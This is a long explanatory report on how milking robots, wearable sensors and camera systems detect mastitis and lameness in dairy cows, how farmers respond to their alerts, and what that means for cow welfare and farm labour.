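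Milkers have a bigger advantage in avoiding false alarms, because a milker who sees clots has already confirmed the case. In *Dairy farmers' considerations for antimicrobial treatment of clinical mastitis*, a study from western Canada, every farmer interviewed described seeing the signs directly as the most important step in identifying a case. One described noticing a change in the udder while touching it with the cup used to disinfect the teats. Some also used cell counts, conductivity or incomplete robot milkings to shortlist cows before looking at the cows themselves. So a comparison between a robot farm's sensors and a milker is fair only if it includes the person who checks the shortlisted cows.

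Robots should also be compared with real milkers rather than ideal ones. At least six of the eight parlour farms in the smaXtec study used the stomach sensor as their main way of detecting mastitis, even though a person attached the milking machine to every cow. Those farms evidently did not rely on milkers to find every case, or perhaps they wanted to find cases earlier than a milker could. Robots seem to find mild mastitis slightly less often than milkers are thought to, and they leave much more of the work to whoever checks the alerts.

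### Finding lame cows from their behaviour

Milking robots don't measure how a cow walks, so most attempts to detect lameness with ordinary farm equipment rely on its effects on behaviour. *Hooves, Sensors, and Signals* (Hudson, Nicodemus and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 studies of automated detection. In one, covering 1,319 cows on 28 farms, cows that lay down for more than 14.5 hours a day had about 16 times the odds of being severely lame. In another, 21 of 38 lame cows became less active seven to ten days before anyone could see a limp. These results suggest that a leg or collar sensor could alert the farmer before a person would notice the lameness, although a cow may also lie down more or move less because of illness, heat or a change in the barn.

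The review reports accuracies from 70% to 98%, but accuracy can be misleading. In a herd where 22% of the cows are lame, a system that never flagged a cow would be 78% accurate. Hudson and colleagues also found that the studies used different definitions of lameness, and they call for more tests across several farms.

In *The Combined Use of Automated Milking System and Sensor Data*, Lemmens, Schodl and colleagues (2023) tested whether such data could detect lameness in 594 cows on ten Austrian farms with milking robots. Trained staff scored how the cows walked every 30 to 42 days. The researchers built a model from those scores, the robots' data on milk yield and milking times, farm records, and activity readings from ear tags and collars. The model detected at least mild lameness with 72% sensitivity and 78% specificity.

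This specificity is about as low as that of the worst mastitis lists, but a larger share of the alerts would be right because lameness is much more common than clinical mastitis. In a herd of 100 cows with 25 lame, the model would flag 18 of the lame cows and 16 or 17 of the sound ones, so about half of its alerts would be right. That list could be a sensible starting point for a farmer planning a hoof-trimming day.

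The model might have done better with more of the robots' data. The manufacturers did not include refused visits, leftover pellets or milking time in the data they transferred, although other studies had linked these to lameness. A lame cow may well skip the extra trips on which the robot would have refused her, so a drop in refused visits could help to identify her.

Lameness and mastitis can also be hard to tell apart from milk data. *Association between Milk Electrical Conductivity Biomarkers with Lameness in Dairy Cows* (Paulauskas, Juozaitienė and colleagues, 2023) compared 64 lame cows with 56 sound ones on a Lithuanian farm and found higher milk conductivity in the lame cows. Many of the lame cows may also have had mastitis, since 77% of them had cell counts of 200,000 or more, compared with 29% of the sound cows. The finding therefore does not establish that lameness itself sets off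 mastitis alerts. Either way, a farmer who checks a cow after a conductivity alert would do well to look at her feet too.

### Cameras that score the walk

A camera can measure gait more directly. CattleEye, a company in Belfast, uses ordinary surveillance cameras mounted above the passage where cows leave the parlour. Its software recognises each cow by her coat and the shape of her head, follows points on her body for about two seconds and gives her a score from 0 (walks well) to 100. *Initial validation of an intelligent video surveillance system for automatic detection* (Anagnostopoulos, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) compared 6,040 of these scores with those of an experienced vet on three British farms.

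The camera and the vet agreed on whether a cow was lame 87% of the time. Much of this agreement would be expected by chance, because most cows are not lame. Two scorers who each called one cow in eight lame at random would agree 78% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. The kappa for the camera and the vet was 0.40, which is only fair to moderate.

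On the cows that all three assessed, however, a second vet flagged only 51% of those that the first vet had called lame, the same share as the camera. Hudson and colleagues cite a study in which kappa between pairs of human scorers ranged from 0.24 to 0.68. If two trained vets disagree this often about which cows are lame, agreement with a vet is a weak test of a camera.

The condition of the cow's feet is a better standard. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues had hoof-trimming records for 84 cows, and their percentages imply that 21 of these had lesions likely to hurt. The camera had flagged 11 of the 21 as lame (52%) and missed the other 10, while the vet had flagged 6 (29%). The camera also flagged 12 of the 63 other cows, and the vet 7. A difference of five cows is far from conclusive, but a camera might well do better because it scores each cow after every milking and averages the scores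 over a week, while the vet had a few seconds with each cow once a week.

A larger study followed, *Evaluation of a fully automated 2-dimensional imaging system* (Siachos, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025), in which four vets carried out 42 scoring sessions on 11 British farms. It reported strong agreement between the camera and the vets, according to *Video-Based Automated Lameness Detection for Dairy Cows*, a paper by a rival group. The rival group objects that CattleEye's method is secret and that an overhead camera cannot see the legs properly. They also note that the vets scored the cows live and could not replay footage, so their scores were not an especially reliable standard.

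Farmers are a much easier standard for sensors to beat, because they miss many lame cows. *Grazing Cow Behavior's Association with Mild and Moderate Lameness* reports that farmers usually estimate lameness at a third or a quarter of its true prevalence, and Paulauskas and colleagues cite a study in which farm managers recognised only 30% of lame cows. Farmers with milking robots in the Canadian survey did better, but they still put the number of lame cows well below the assessors' figure. A camera that found half of the cows with painful feet every week would improve detection on many farms.

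The British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) is introducing AI monitoring on all 46 farms that supply its milk. According to FarmingUK's *AI welfare cameras rolled out across 46 M&S dairy farms* (2026), the system uses cameras already installed in the parlours and tracks mobility, body condition, lying, feeding and social behaviour. It combines some of these measures into a "cow comfort score". M&S presents the system as an addition to regular visits by independent vets, which is the right way to use it on current evidence. DairyReporter's *M&S backs AI-powered herd monitoring as part of dairy welfare drive* (2026) reports that farmers in the trials used the data to change bedding, feeding times and the design of some stalls.

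M&S says that the algorithm performs to the standard of a trained welfare assessor. The CattleEye studies give this some support for lameness, but they tested only how well the system scored the cows' walk, not whether a high comfort score means that a cow is comfortable. The changes to bedding and stalls do not show that the cows benefited either, because neither report gives figures for lameness or injuries before and after the changes.

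Like the foot-bath on Jerram's English farm, these cameras depend on the whole herd leaving the parlour by the same route. A camera above the exit of a milking robot could in principle score every cow too, one at a time. But a cow might take only a few steps before turning, and one that stopped coming to the robot would not be filmed. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues tested the system only on cows leaving parlours, so its accuracy on a robot farm is unknown.

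### Pain, fear and overall welfare in routine records

Farms also produce a lot of data for purposes other than welfare, such as milk tests, birth and death registers and slaughterhouse reports. If these records could identify farms with poor welfare, inspectors would know which farms to visit. Lutz, Zwygart and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Based Variables Used as Indicators of Dairy Cow Welfare at Farm Level*, reviewed 13 studies that compared such records with conditions on the farms.

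Cow deaths are a fair guide to lameness, one of the main causes of pain, which no record measures directly. Several studies found more cows with severe lameness on farms where more cows died. In 40 Danish herds, cow mortality alone identified those with a lot of lameness with an AUC of 0.76. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen problem farm above a randomly chosen farm without the problem, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. An AUC of 0.76 is good enough to help decide which farms to visit first, but penalising a farm on that basis would be unfair. Mortality also reveals a bad farm late, after some of its cows have died.

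Milk yield and tests of tank milk are poor guides to cow welfare. In a study of 125 French farms, herds with worse scores for injury and disease gave more milk, probably because high-yielding cows are under more physical strain. Yield had no significant link with the farms' overall welfare score. Another study, of 287 Italian farms, found only weak relationships between tests of tank milk and welfare assessments.

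The records were not much better at identifying farms that had broken welfare law. Two Irish studies of 18 cattle herds with confirmed offences, five of them dairy herds, found that these herds tended to register calves late, bury carcasses on the farm and send more animals to knackeries. The researchers still judged these signs too unreliable to identify offenders. In Denmark, inspectors visited 73 farms and found that 23 had left sick animals outside a sick pen or kept animals that should have been put down. The model that best predicted these offences used uneven yields among young cows, a high tank cell count and an unusually low number of veterinary treatments. On some farms, few recorded treatments may mean that sick cows are going untreated. A monitoring scheme that rewarded farms for low treatment numbers would make this worse.

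Fear of people was the hardest problem to predict. In a study of 196 Dutch farms, researchers used 46 measures from routine records to predict which farms had severe problems on each of 22 welfare measures. For avoidance distance, which measures fear of people, the model's AUC was 0.57, barely better than chance. A later attempt that added housing data also did poorly. Milking robots collect far more detailed data than these studies used, which might help with lameness or disease. The data are less likely to help with fear, because no person is present when the robot milks a cow, so someone still has to approach her to see how she reacts to people.

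## What farmers do when a sensor raises an alert

Much of a sensor's benefit seems to depend on what people do with its alerts. In the two studies that recorded farmers' responses most closely, farmers left most alerts unchecked. But in a trial that required staff to examine every flagged cow, they found more illness and fewer cows left the herd.

### A year of alerts on four Kentucky farms

*On-farm use of disease alerts generated by precision dairy technology* (2020) followed 1,171 cows on four commercial farms in Kentucky from October 2015 to October 2016. Each cow wore a leg tag that measured her steps and lying time, and a collar that measured her eating time. Software compared each cow with her own average over the previous ten days and issued an alert if any of the three measures fell by at least 30%. The farmers got a daily list of alerts and sorted them into three groups: those they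 believed and checked by looking at the cow, those they believed but did not check, and those they doubted and did not check.

The sensors produced 24,012 alerts in the year, or about 16 a day on each farm. Farmers believed 55% of the alerts, doubted 8%, and did not sort the other 37%, but they went to look at the cow for only 21% of all alerts.

A farmer who believed an alert accepted that the cow had really eaten or walked less, but not necessarily that she was ill. Eckelkamp and Bewley's conference poster on the same farms, *Producer perception of precision dairy monitoring technology health alerts*, lists the farmers' reasons for not checking the cow. Sometimes the change seemed too small to worry about, or the farmer had no time. Other changes coincided with a change in the weather, a hoof trimming or a vet's visit. A cow who has spent the morning waiting for the hoof trimmer will have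 odd data for that day, and a farmer who knows why doesn't need to look at her.

The poster's slightly larger preliminary count shows how much the farms differed:

| Share of alerts | Farm 1 | Farm 2 | Farm 3 | Farm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed and checked | 2% | 7% | 28% | 44% |
| Believed but not checked | 42% | 45% | 32% | 17% |
| Doubted and not checked | 4% | 10% | 20% | 1% |
| Never sorted | 52% | 38% | 20% | 38% |

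In the final count, the share of alerts that farmers checked ranged from 2% to 45%. Farmers were more likely to check on working days, on days with 20 alerts or fewer, and when the cow was in early lactation. They took alerts about eating, activity or several behaviours at once more seriously than alerts about lying time alone. As the year went on, they became more likely to ignore alerts completely.

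In Eckelkamp and Bewley's *Precision dairy technology-generated health alert accuracy and disease prediction*, the alerts were not very good, with a sensitivity of 13% to 48% and a specificity of 91% to 97%. Those figures depend on the illnesses that the farmers and the lead researcher recorded, and a farmer who doesn't look at a cow is unlikely to record that she is ill. Some of the "false" alerts may therefore have been correct. Still, farmers have little reason to follow up every alert from a system that misses more than half of the known cases.

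The study tested wearable sensors, not the alert lists of milking robots, which limits what we can conclude from it about robot farms. A drop in eating time could mean almost any disease or none, whereas a conductivity alert points to the udder, and often to one quarter of it. Farmers with robots might therefore check a larger share of their alerts. But ignoring an alert could also matter more on a robot farm, because in a parlour a milker is beside the cow again within about half a day, whether or not anyone read the list.

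### Seven Dutch farms with milking robots

A smaller study did look at robot alerts, and found even less checking. Klaske Buma, then a veterinary student, carried it out on seven farms with Lely robots around one village in the north of the Netherlands. According to *Mastitis detection on farms with an AMS* (2013), an account by a colleague who presented the results, each farm was visited five times, and each time the farmer answered questions about the alerts on that day's list. Milk from each udder quarter of every cow on the list was then checked visually for clinical mastitis and tested chemically for subclinical mastitis.

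The farmers checked only 15 of the 421 alerts. Ten of those 15 turned out to be clinical mastitis, but so did 29 of the 406 alerts they did not check. They therefore missed 74% of the clinical cases on their alert lists, even though only motivated farmers could join the study.

What they did check, they chose well. They looked for a worrying change in yield, a failed milking, or high conductivity on a day when there were clots on the milk filter. The filter strains milk from the whole herd, so clots show that some cow has mastitis but not which one. Farmers tended to skip a cow if the filter was clean, if her yield was steady, if she was often on the list, or if they were short of time. The last column of this table assumes that each check takes five minutes:

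| Alerts | Number | Clinical mastitis | Minutes of checking per case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the farmer | 15 | 10 (67%) | 8 |
| Not checked | 406 | 29 (7%) | 70 |
| New on the list | 227 | 30 (13%) | 38 |
| Repeated | 194 | 9 (5%) | 108 |

The farmers picked out the easy cases and did not look for the others. Skipping repeated alerts saves a lot of work, but nearly a quarter of the clinical cases were among the repeated alerts, and 42% of those alerts came from subclinical mastitis.

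The 74% figure, which Dutch farming papers picked up from a tweet, is easy to overinterpret. The farmers had not found those cases by the time of the visit, but they might have found some of them later that day. The colleague who presented the study acknowledged not knowing how bad the delay was for the cows. Some might have recovered untreated, and treatment a few days later might have worked just as well. According to the same account, even farmers who check milk by hand often see a few clots, squirt until the milk runs clear and then deliver the rest, though European rules require them to keep it back.

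Farmers in Bavaria describe themselves as more diligent. *Survey on dairy farmers' management practices* (Bausewein, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports answers from 47 farmers whose robots the same team had tested earlier. About 53% said they often checked a newly flagged cow within 12 hours, while 42% waited for four or more warnings in a row. For a cow milked 2.7 times a day, the fourth warning comes about 27 hours after the first. The Dutch farmers tended to do almost the opposite of waiting for repeated warnings, skipping cows that kept reappearing. Waiting filters out one-off blips and skipping repeats filters out chronic cases, but a farmer who did both would check very few cows.

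### Trials in which staff examined the flagged cows

A group at Cornell University has tested what happens when alerts do lead to examinations. Its trials used a collar that measures cud-chewing and activity in newly calved cows, which have the highest risk of disease. Software turns the readings into a health score out of 100, and a score below 86 raises an alert.

The group first tested the collar on a New York dairy where staff examined cows daily for ten days after calving without seeing the collar data (Stangaferro, Perez and Giordano, 2019, *Ruminate on this*). The collars flagged 97 of 104 cases of digestive and metabolic disease (93%), on average about two days before staff diagnosed them. They were less sensitive to mastitis, which Stangaferro and colleagues thought staff might detect better by looking at the milk and feeling the udder. They also warned that when an alert comes early,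 the person who checks the cow may find no clear signs and not know what to treat.

The first trial compared alerts with very thorough checks by staff. Perez, Cabrera and Giordano, in *Effect of automating health monitoring on detection of health disorders*, randomly assigned 1,243 cows to two groups that lived together. Staff examined every cow in one group daily for the first ten days, then only if her yield fell or she looked ill. In the other group, they examined a cow only if she had an alert from the collar, a drop in yield or visible signs of illness. They found at least one disease in 30.4% of the cows examined daily and 25.3% of the others. Neither milk yield nor the share of cows sold or dead (15.2% against 12.3%) differed significantly between the groups.

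Staff could therefore examine far fewer cows without measurable harm, at least as long as they also watched the herd for signs of illness. According to the Cornell team's Ag Proud article, *Automated health monitoring using sensors*, about 15% to 20% of cows never set off an alert, and staff diagnosed them only because they looked ill.

The New York Farm Viability Institute, which funds farm research, supported this trial. The farm had about 2,100 cows and a milking parlour, so people still handled every cow at milking. The farm bought the system after the trial, and Farm Progress (2019) quotes it as saying that it could potentially add 300 cows without necessarily adding labour. A farm may therefore use the time that sensors save on checking healthy cows to keep a larger herd, rather than to care for sick cows.

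The second trial is closer to the choice most farms face, because the alternative to the sensors was just a daily walk through the pen. Staff on a commercial dairy in Colorado chose cows for examination either by eye or by automated alerts, which came from the collar or from a drop in milk yield. Hoard's Dairyman's *Decisions must stem from data* reports that this was the only difference between the groups and that sick cows in both got the same treatments. Dairy Herd Management's *The Cost of Missing Sick Fresh Cows* gives the results for 1,192 cows:

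| | Chosen by eye | Chosen by alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Examined, days 3 to 21 after calving | 24% | 61% |
| Diagnosed with at least one disorder | 22% | 37% |
| Treated | 20% | 33% |
| Milk, days 2 to 21 | 495 kg | 523 kg |
| Sold or dead by day 100 | 17% | 12% |

For every 100 cows, the alerts led staff to examine 37 more and to find 15 more that were ill, so about two in five of the extra examinations found illness. The milk and the number of cows leaving the herd are better evidence than the extra diagnoses, since people who examine more cows will find more illness. With about 600 cows in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap as wide as 17% against 12%.

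The extra care that cows got with the alerts also paid for itself. Cash flow up to day 100 was about $11 per cow higher with the alerts, a small gain for a farm, after allowing for the cost of monitoring and treatment. When the researchers varied prices in 10,000 simulations, cash flow was higher with the alerts in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

There are two reasons to expect a smaller benefit on an ordinary farm. Because of how the trial farm organised its work, cows chosen by eye waited until the next day to be examined, so part of the benefit may have come from avoiding that delay. The trial also required staff to act on the alerts, and a farm that checked 2% of them, as one in Kentucky did, would get very little from buying the same collars. Neither Ag Proud nor Dairy Herd Management reports how the Colorado cows were milked or who funded the trial.

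Staff can also overtreat cows after an alert. Pries and colleagues report that in the smaXtec study, cows received antibiotics, a painkiller or both after 79 of the 102 alerts, about twice the number of alerts that proved correct.

### Is ignoring an alert neglect or sensible triage?

Examining every flagged cow makes sense in the three weeks after calving, when more than a third of the cows fall ill. It is harder to justify for mastitis alerts across a whole herd. At the rates for the Lely list in the Bavarian field test, a farm with two robots and 120 cows would have about four cows with clinical mastitis. The list would include three of them and 16 cows without it. Checking all 19 would take about 96 minutes, assuming five minutes each. Checking the cows on the other makes' main lists would take from about 60 minutes to more than two hours.

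That is a lot of time for a farm that bought robots to save labour. The Bavarian farmers in the survey, who typically had about 65 cows, estimated that they spent around 10 minutes a day checking udders in the barn, on top of 5 minutes reading the list. Checking every cow on a Lely list for a herd of that size would take about 50 minutes. The actual time needed is probably less than these calculations suggest, because many cows stay on the list for days and don't need a full check each time. Even so, when Pfrombeck et al. (2025) modelled the return on a wearable sensor system, their assumptions about labour strongly influenced the result.

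So some triage is unavoidable, and a farmer who checks fewer than 19 cows isn't necessarily neglecting the rest. One way to tell triage from neglect is to see whether farmers decide what to check by the cows' risk or by what suits their own schedule. The Kentucky farmers favoured cows in early lactation and cows with several changes at once, which is good triage. But they also checked less outside the working week, although cows presumably fall ill just as often then. It is also implausible that cows on one farm needed a visit 20 times as often as cows on another, when all four farms used the same alert rule. The growing tendency to ignore alerts is harder to classify, because it could be fatigue or a reasonable response to a year of alerts that seldom led to anything.

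The Dutch farmers' choices also look like triage, but with a very high threshold for checking a cow. They checked alerts that had a two-in-three chance of being clinical mastitis and left unchecked those that had a one-in-fourteen chance. A farmer who thinks only about money might well defend this. Most clinical cases are mild, as they were in the Bavarian test. Finding a mild case a day sooner may earn the farmer nothing, and it obliges them to throw away the cow's milk.

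### Counting the cow's pain

The calculation changes if the cow's interests count as well. A check is worth making when

chance that the cow is sick × (farmer's gain + pain spared) > cost of the check

On the 120-cow farm, the 96 minutes of checking cost €32 at a wage of €20 an hour. If finding a case of mastitis a day earlier saves the farmer €4 on average, finding the three cases saves €12, and the farmer loses €20 by checking the whole list. Checking is still worthwhile if sparing a cow a day of untreated mastitis is worth €7 or more. The wage and the €4 are invented for the example, and a large enough saving would justify checking the list for financial reasons alone. Nobody has a good estimate of what sparing a cow that day is worth. Mild mastitis may hurt little, in which case even €7 could be too much.

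Severe mastitis creates less conflict between the cow's welfare and the farmer's finances, because a cow who may die within days is also an expensive loss. But she is hard to find, since only about one in 80 of the Bavarian cases was severe. If the alert list detected severe cases no better than mild ones, a farmer working through it in no particular order would make about 480 checks, or 40 hours of work, for each severe case found. Her pain is a strong reason to find her quickly, but checking every alert with equal care is a poor way to do that.

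The farmer's interests and the cow's differ most when the cow is in pain but not worth much money. Lely's own data suggest that this affects how long cows wait for treatment. In *How farmers make 'sense' from sensor data*, De Jong, Hempenius and van der Kamp analysed 79,230 mastitis treatments on 2,504 farms in seven countries. Older cows and cows later in lactation spent longer on the alert list before treatment. Farmers were quicker to treat cows with a high expected yield, and also those with a very low one, which the Lely team took to be severe cases. The team concluded that farmers "make an economic decision to treat".

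The records show when farmers treated cows but not why. Older cows are more likely to have chronic infections, which antibiotics often fail to cure, so some of the delay may have been medically justified. The analysis also leaves out every cow that was flagged but never treated. But the pattern is what we would expect if farmers ranked cows by the milk they stood to lose. An old cow near the end of her lactation feels no less pain than a young one, and a farmer who took pain seriously would at least check her, and might give her a painkiller even if antibiotics weren't worth the cost.

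### Shorter lists in a better order

The simplest way to cut the number of alerts is to raise the threshold. Penn State Extension's *Precision livestock farming dairy technologies* recommends adjusting thresholds to each farm's environment and routine, because farmers often ignore systems that raise too many false alerts. But a higher threshold also drops sick cows from the list, as the Bavarian test showed. Sorting the list by how likely each cow is to need help keeps those cows on it and lets the farmer start with the most likely cases.

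Software could copy the Dutch farmers by listing first any cow whose conductivity, yield and failed milkings all suggest a problem, since the robot already records all three. In Kentucky, alerts for several behaviours at once made up 13% of the total, or about two a day per farm, which any farmer has time to check. Ranking alerts this way would be useful only if cows with several signs are ill more often than the rest, which seems likely but needs testing on each system.

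The severity of a possible illness matters as much as its probability. According to the survey paper by Bausewein and colleagues, Mollenhorst and colleagues concluded from a 2012 study of what farmers want that alerts should come quickly, rarely be false and show how severe the case is. A farm could keep a short urgent list of cows that might be seriously ill, such as one whose yield has collapsed or who has stopped coming to the robot, and somebody would have to see those cows within hours. Mild cases could go on a second list for the next round of the barn. Sorting alerts this way would serve the cows better than ordering them by expected profit, and it would take much less time than treating all 19 as equally urgent.

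Repeated alerts need their own rule, because it works poorly either to skip them all or to wait for a repeat before checking a cow. A farmer could check each cow when she first appears on the alert list, give her a quick chemical test for subclinical mastitis, and record the result. The software could then leave her off the list until her readings got worse or a set number of days had passed. Bausewein and colleagues suggest regular checks of cows whose monthly cell counts stay high, because these cows cause many of the false alerts. Such outside information may not help to sort the alerts themselves, since Steeneveld and colleagues, cited in the survey paper, found that data from outside the robot did not help to separate true alerts from false ones.

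Better algorithms might help by detecting more sick cows, but they can also raise more alerts, which might lead farmers to check fewer of those cows. When Eckelkamp and Bewley applied machine learning to the Kentucky data, sensitivity rose to between 67% and 90%, while specificity ranged from 42% to 87%. In a herd of 300 mostly healthy cows, even 87% specificity would mean nearly 40 false alerts a day, about twice the number at which the Kentucky farmers became less willing to check.

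Sorting the alert list can't help a sick cow who isn't on it. The 120-cow farm has one such cow at any given time, and in the first Cornell trial, staff found such cows by watching the herd. If triage saves a farmer an hour a day, using some of that time to walk slowly through the barn may do more good than checking the alerts at the bottom of the list.

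## Interviews and questionnaires on farmers' attention and skill

A farmer who buys a milking robot can spend the time it saves among the cows, at the computer or away from the farm. Researchers in several countries have asked farmers how they use that time and whether they still know their cows. Most farmers with robots said that the work was easier, the cows were calmer and illness was easier to spot, though some worried about losing the ability to judge a cow by eye. Their answers are good evidence of how their days had changed, but weaker evidence that they notice more than they used to, because the answers rest on the farmers' own impressions.

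### Time saved and time moved

Farmers usually adopted milking robots to change their working day. Straete, Vik and Hansen (2017) interviewed 26 farmers with robots in Rogaland, south-western Norway. The farmers' main motives were flexible hours, less physical work and keeping up with where they thought dairy farming was going. Many Canadian farmers seem to have got what they wanted. King, Matson and DeVries (2021), in *Connecting farmer mental health with cow health and welfare on dairy farms*, cite a survey by Tse and colleagues in which farmers strongly agreed that robots had improved their quality of life. They had more time for their families and for rest, and some had less neck and back pain.

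*Farmers' Perceptions on Implementing Automatic Milking Systems in Large USA Dairies* (Lage, Marques and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2021 online survey of 27 farms in 13 states. Each farm had at least seven robots, and the robots milked an average of 819 cows per farm. About three-quarters of the farmers who answered the question said that labour costs had fallen. But fewer than half agreed that the robots had improved their own quality of life, perhaps because owners and managers of herds that size were not doing much of the milking before. Their full-time employees mostly worked 40 to 60 hours a week, and on nearly half the farms employees spent two to five hours a day fetching cows.

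British farmers disagreed about how to use the time that robots saved. *Robotic milking technologies and renegotiating situated ethical relationships on UK dairy farms* (Holloway, Wilkinson and Bear, 2014) draws on interviews with 24 farmers, half of whom used robots, and on observations, some of them filmed, of daily life on three farms. Some farmers thought they should spend the extra time watching and managing the cows. Others preferred to do different work or have more leisure. One farmer who milked in a parlour had heard that robot owners spent as long with their cows as before, and thought this was madness: "Why would you automate a job just to stand in the cowshed?"

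That farmer's attitude is reasonable for somebody who said he isn't mad on cows, but it is a problem for the claim that robots give farmers more time to look after their animals. Robots do save farmers time, and the farmers decide how to use it. On the Australian farms that Wildridge and colleagues followed, farmers on average spent most of the saved time away from the cows.

Farmers' reports of how much they watch their cows can also mislead. For *Farmers' representations of the effects of precision livestock farming on human-animal relationships* (2020), Kling-Eveillard, Allain and colleagues interviewed farmers on 25 farms in Brittany in 2016 and then gave them a questionnaire. Ten of the farms kept dairy cows, eight sows and seven broiler chickens, and all used sensors or automated equipment. Some farmers said they now spent more time with their animals, and others said less. But for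 many, "observing" the animals included looking at data about them on a computer. A farmer could therefore truthfully report more observation while spending less time in the barn.

### Alarms at night and lists in the morning

Milking robots phone the farmer when they break down at night. In Holloway and Bear's *Bovine and human becomings in histories of dairy technologies*, which draws on the same British project, farmers said these calls could interrupt their free time and sleep. The paper gives no figures for how often this happened. In the Canadian study by King and colleagues, 11 of the 28 farmers did more than three-quarters of the farm work themselves, so they presumably took most of the calls too.

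Automatic milking also changes the daily routine. Kaarlenkaski, who did fieldwork on Finnish robot farms and read articles in a farming trade journal, describes both farmers and cows struggling to learn the new system. In Brittany, only five of the 25 farmers started the day by looking at their animals, while the rest looked at the computer first. On one British farm, the first person in had to read five standard reports, and there were set procedures for acting on them.

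A routine like that doesn't depend on one person's memory, and a new employee can follow it. The risk is that people come to assume a cow with no alert has no problem. When Kling-Eveillard and colleagues asked farmers to describe a good animal, some spoke of the "invisible animal" that never triggers an alert. But the robots in the Bavarian field test missed many cows with visibly abnormal milk, so some cows that trigger no alert are ill.

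Farmers also differ greatly in how much they use the data. On some of the British farms the robot's records had become central to managing the herd, while other farmers didn't know what the robot recorded or couldn't make much use of it. Manufacturers said that better management depended on farmers using the extra data and changing their approach, according to *Robotic and Information Technologies in UK Dairy Farming*, a brochure from the British project. One manufacturer told Holloway and Bear that the computer would force a poor manager to look after his cows properly, but also that some farmers bought robots believing that everything would be automatic, which rather undermines the first claim.

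Most of the large American farms were positive about the information they got:

| Change that farmers perceived after switching to robots | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|
| Calmer cows | 93% |
| Sick cows easier to detect | 88% |
| More comfortable cows | 62% |
| Less lameness | 62% |
| Lameness easier to detect | 60% |
| Better management of mastitis | 58% |
| Better cow health overall | 37% |
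| Less clinical mastitis | 33% |

Far more farmers thought illness had become easier to detect than thought their cows had become healthier. Better detection may be uncovering cases that used to go unnoticed, or the screen may make farmers feel well informed without helping the cows much. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and Lage and colleagues call for checking the farmers' impressions against herd records.

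There is good reason to check farmers' accounts of their own attention. Lage and colleagues cite a Canadian survey in which about 60% of dairy producers were wrong about, or unaware of, how their milk yield and cell count had changed. Farmers see both figures regularly, and their pay depends partly on them. They are unlikely to be better at remembering how quickly they used to notice a sick cow. Similarly, 59% of the American farmers said that they checked all the cows with mastitis alerts, whereas a student who recorded how Dutch farmers responded to such alerts found that they had left nearly all of the cows unchecked.

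### Calmer cows and what "freedom" means

British farmers with robots often described their herds as quiet, relaxed or "chilled out". One of them, whom the researchers call Simon, installed robots for his 120 Holsteins in East Yorkshire in 2006, after having trouble finding staff. He said that before the robots, the cows would run up and down when somebody came into the shed, but now they took no notice of groups of 30 or 40 visitors. Another farmer found it easier to dab paint on cows ready for insemination, because they stood still as he approached.

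These accounts fit the shorter avoidance distances that Wildridge and colleagues measured. Some farmers thought that handling the cows less was the reason. One said that the less he was in the shed "messing with the cows", the better things went. He may well be right that this makes them less afraid of people, but a farmer who stays out of the shed to keep his cows calm will also see less of them.

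Farmers may be less reliable when they describe how the cows treat one another. Some told Holloway and Bear that bullying had declined because the herd no longer moved as a group and each cow could choose when to be milked. But dominant cows still pushed ahead of others in the herd that researchers filmed in Wisconsin. A farmer who spends little time near the waiting area could easily miss this, especially at night.

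Herds may also look calmer partly because farmers remove the cows that cope badly, even if no individual cow has changed. One British farmer had sold five or six cows because "mentally they couldn't take it". On the American farms, behaviour and udder shape had overtaken poor fertility as the main reasons for culling. Removing these cows can't explain why Simon's cows were quieter "from day one", but it could exaggerate the long-term effect.

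Manufacturers present the robots as giving cows freedom. One representative said that "the cow takes control of her own destiny". Holloway and his colleagues give several reasons to distrust this language. A Dutch scientist who had worked on robots in the 1980s told them about an early experiment in which students attached milking machines by hand, day and night, to cows that came to a feeding station. Such research showed that cows would not come regularly just to be milked, so designers built the robot around feed.

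Freedom and control can go together, as they did on Simon's farm. He refused to use one-way gates because he thought they forced the cows, but he designed the shed so that the cows would "go around in circles" between the robot, the feed and their beds. He also kept them indoors all year, partly to control what they ate and partly because he had no time to fetch them from a field. *Re-capturing bovine life* (2014), a companion paper by the same researchers, calls such arrangements a re-enclosure of the cow's life, contrary to the talk of liberation.

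The control also works through data, because the robot's records of each cow's visits and yield let the farmer single out cows that don't behave as the system requires. Simon had two cows that would lie in their stalls and let the milk drip out unless he brought them to the robot. He called them lazy and said they weren't lame and had nothing wrong with them, which suggests he had considered other explanations. But calling a cow lazy when she misses milkings is risky, because the farmer may then stop looking for a cause.

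None of this shows that cows are worse off with robots. A cow in a parlour herd can't choose when she is milked, and Holloway and colleagues say they don't think robots raise more or harder ethical problems than parlours. They mainly criticise the claim that the cow can now look after herself. They quote Heutinck and Driessen, who wrote in 2007 that the idea of good farming was shifting from caring for animals towards "allowing the animals to take good care of themselves". Cows may be able to do this when deciding when to eat or lie down, but they need people to treat mastitis.

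### Farmers' mental health and lame cows

If noticing illness depends on the farmer, the farmer's state of mind could matter as much as the equipment. King and colleagues visited 28 farms with milking robots in Ontario between May and October 2019 to look for a connection between farmers' state of mind and their cows' health. A trained observer scored the gait and body condition of at least 30 cows per farm, and the milk-recording organisation supplied cell counts. The farmers filled in an online questionnaire of standard psychological scales. Ten questions measured how stressed they had felt over the past month, for a score out of 40. Seven questions on anxiety and seven on depression gave two separate scores, each out of 21, and another ten measured resilience, meaning the ability to cope with hardship.

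The table shows how much higher or lower the scores were, on average, with the other factors in each model held constant. The first row expresses the published logarithmic-scale coefficients as a comparison of two farms.

| Difference between farms or farmers | Stress (out of 40) | Anxiety (out of 21) | Depression (out of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of cows severely lame rather than none | +6.9 | +3.5 | No clear link |
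| Automated rather than manual feeding | −6.5 | −3.6 | −2.8 |
| Working mostly alone | No clear link | +2.1 | +3.1 |
| Woman rather than man | +7.3 | +5.8 | +2.6 |

A seven-point difference in stress would be large, since the average score was 16.8. But the link with severe lameness rests on very few animals. On average, 2.4% of cows were severely lame, or less than one cow in a sample of 30, and the worst farms had 10%, or three in 30. Lameness of all degrees affected 26.5% of the cows and had no clear link with any of the scores. The researchers also tested 15 characteristics against each scale and kept results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance. With so many tests on 28 farms, some of the associations are probably accidental.

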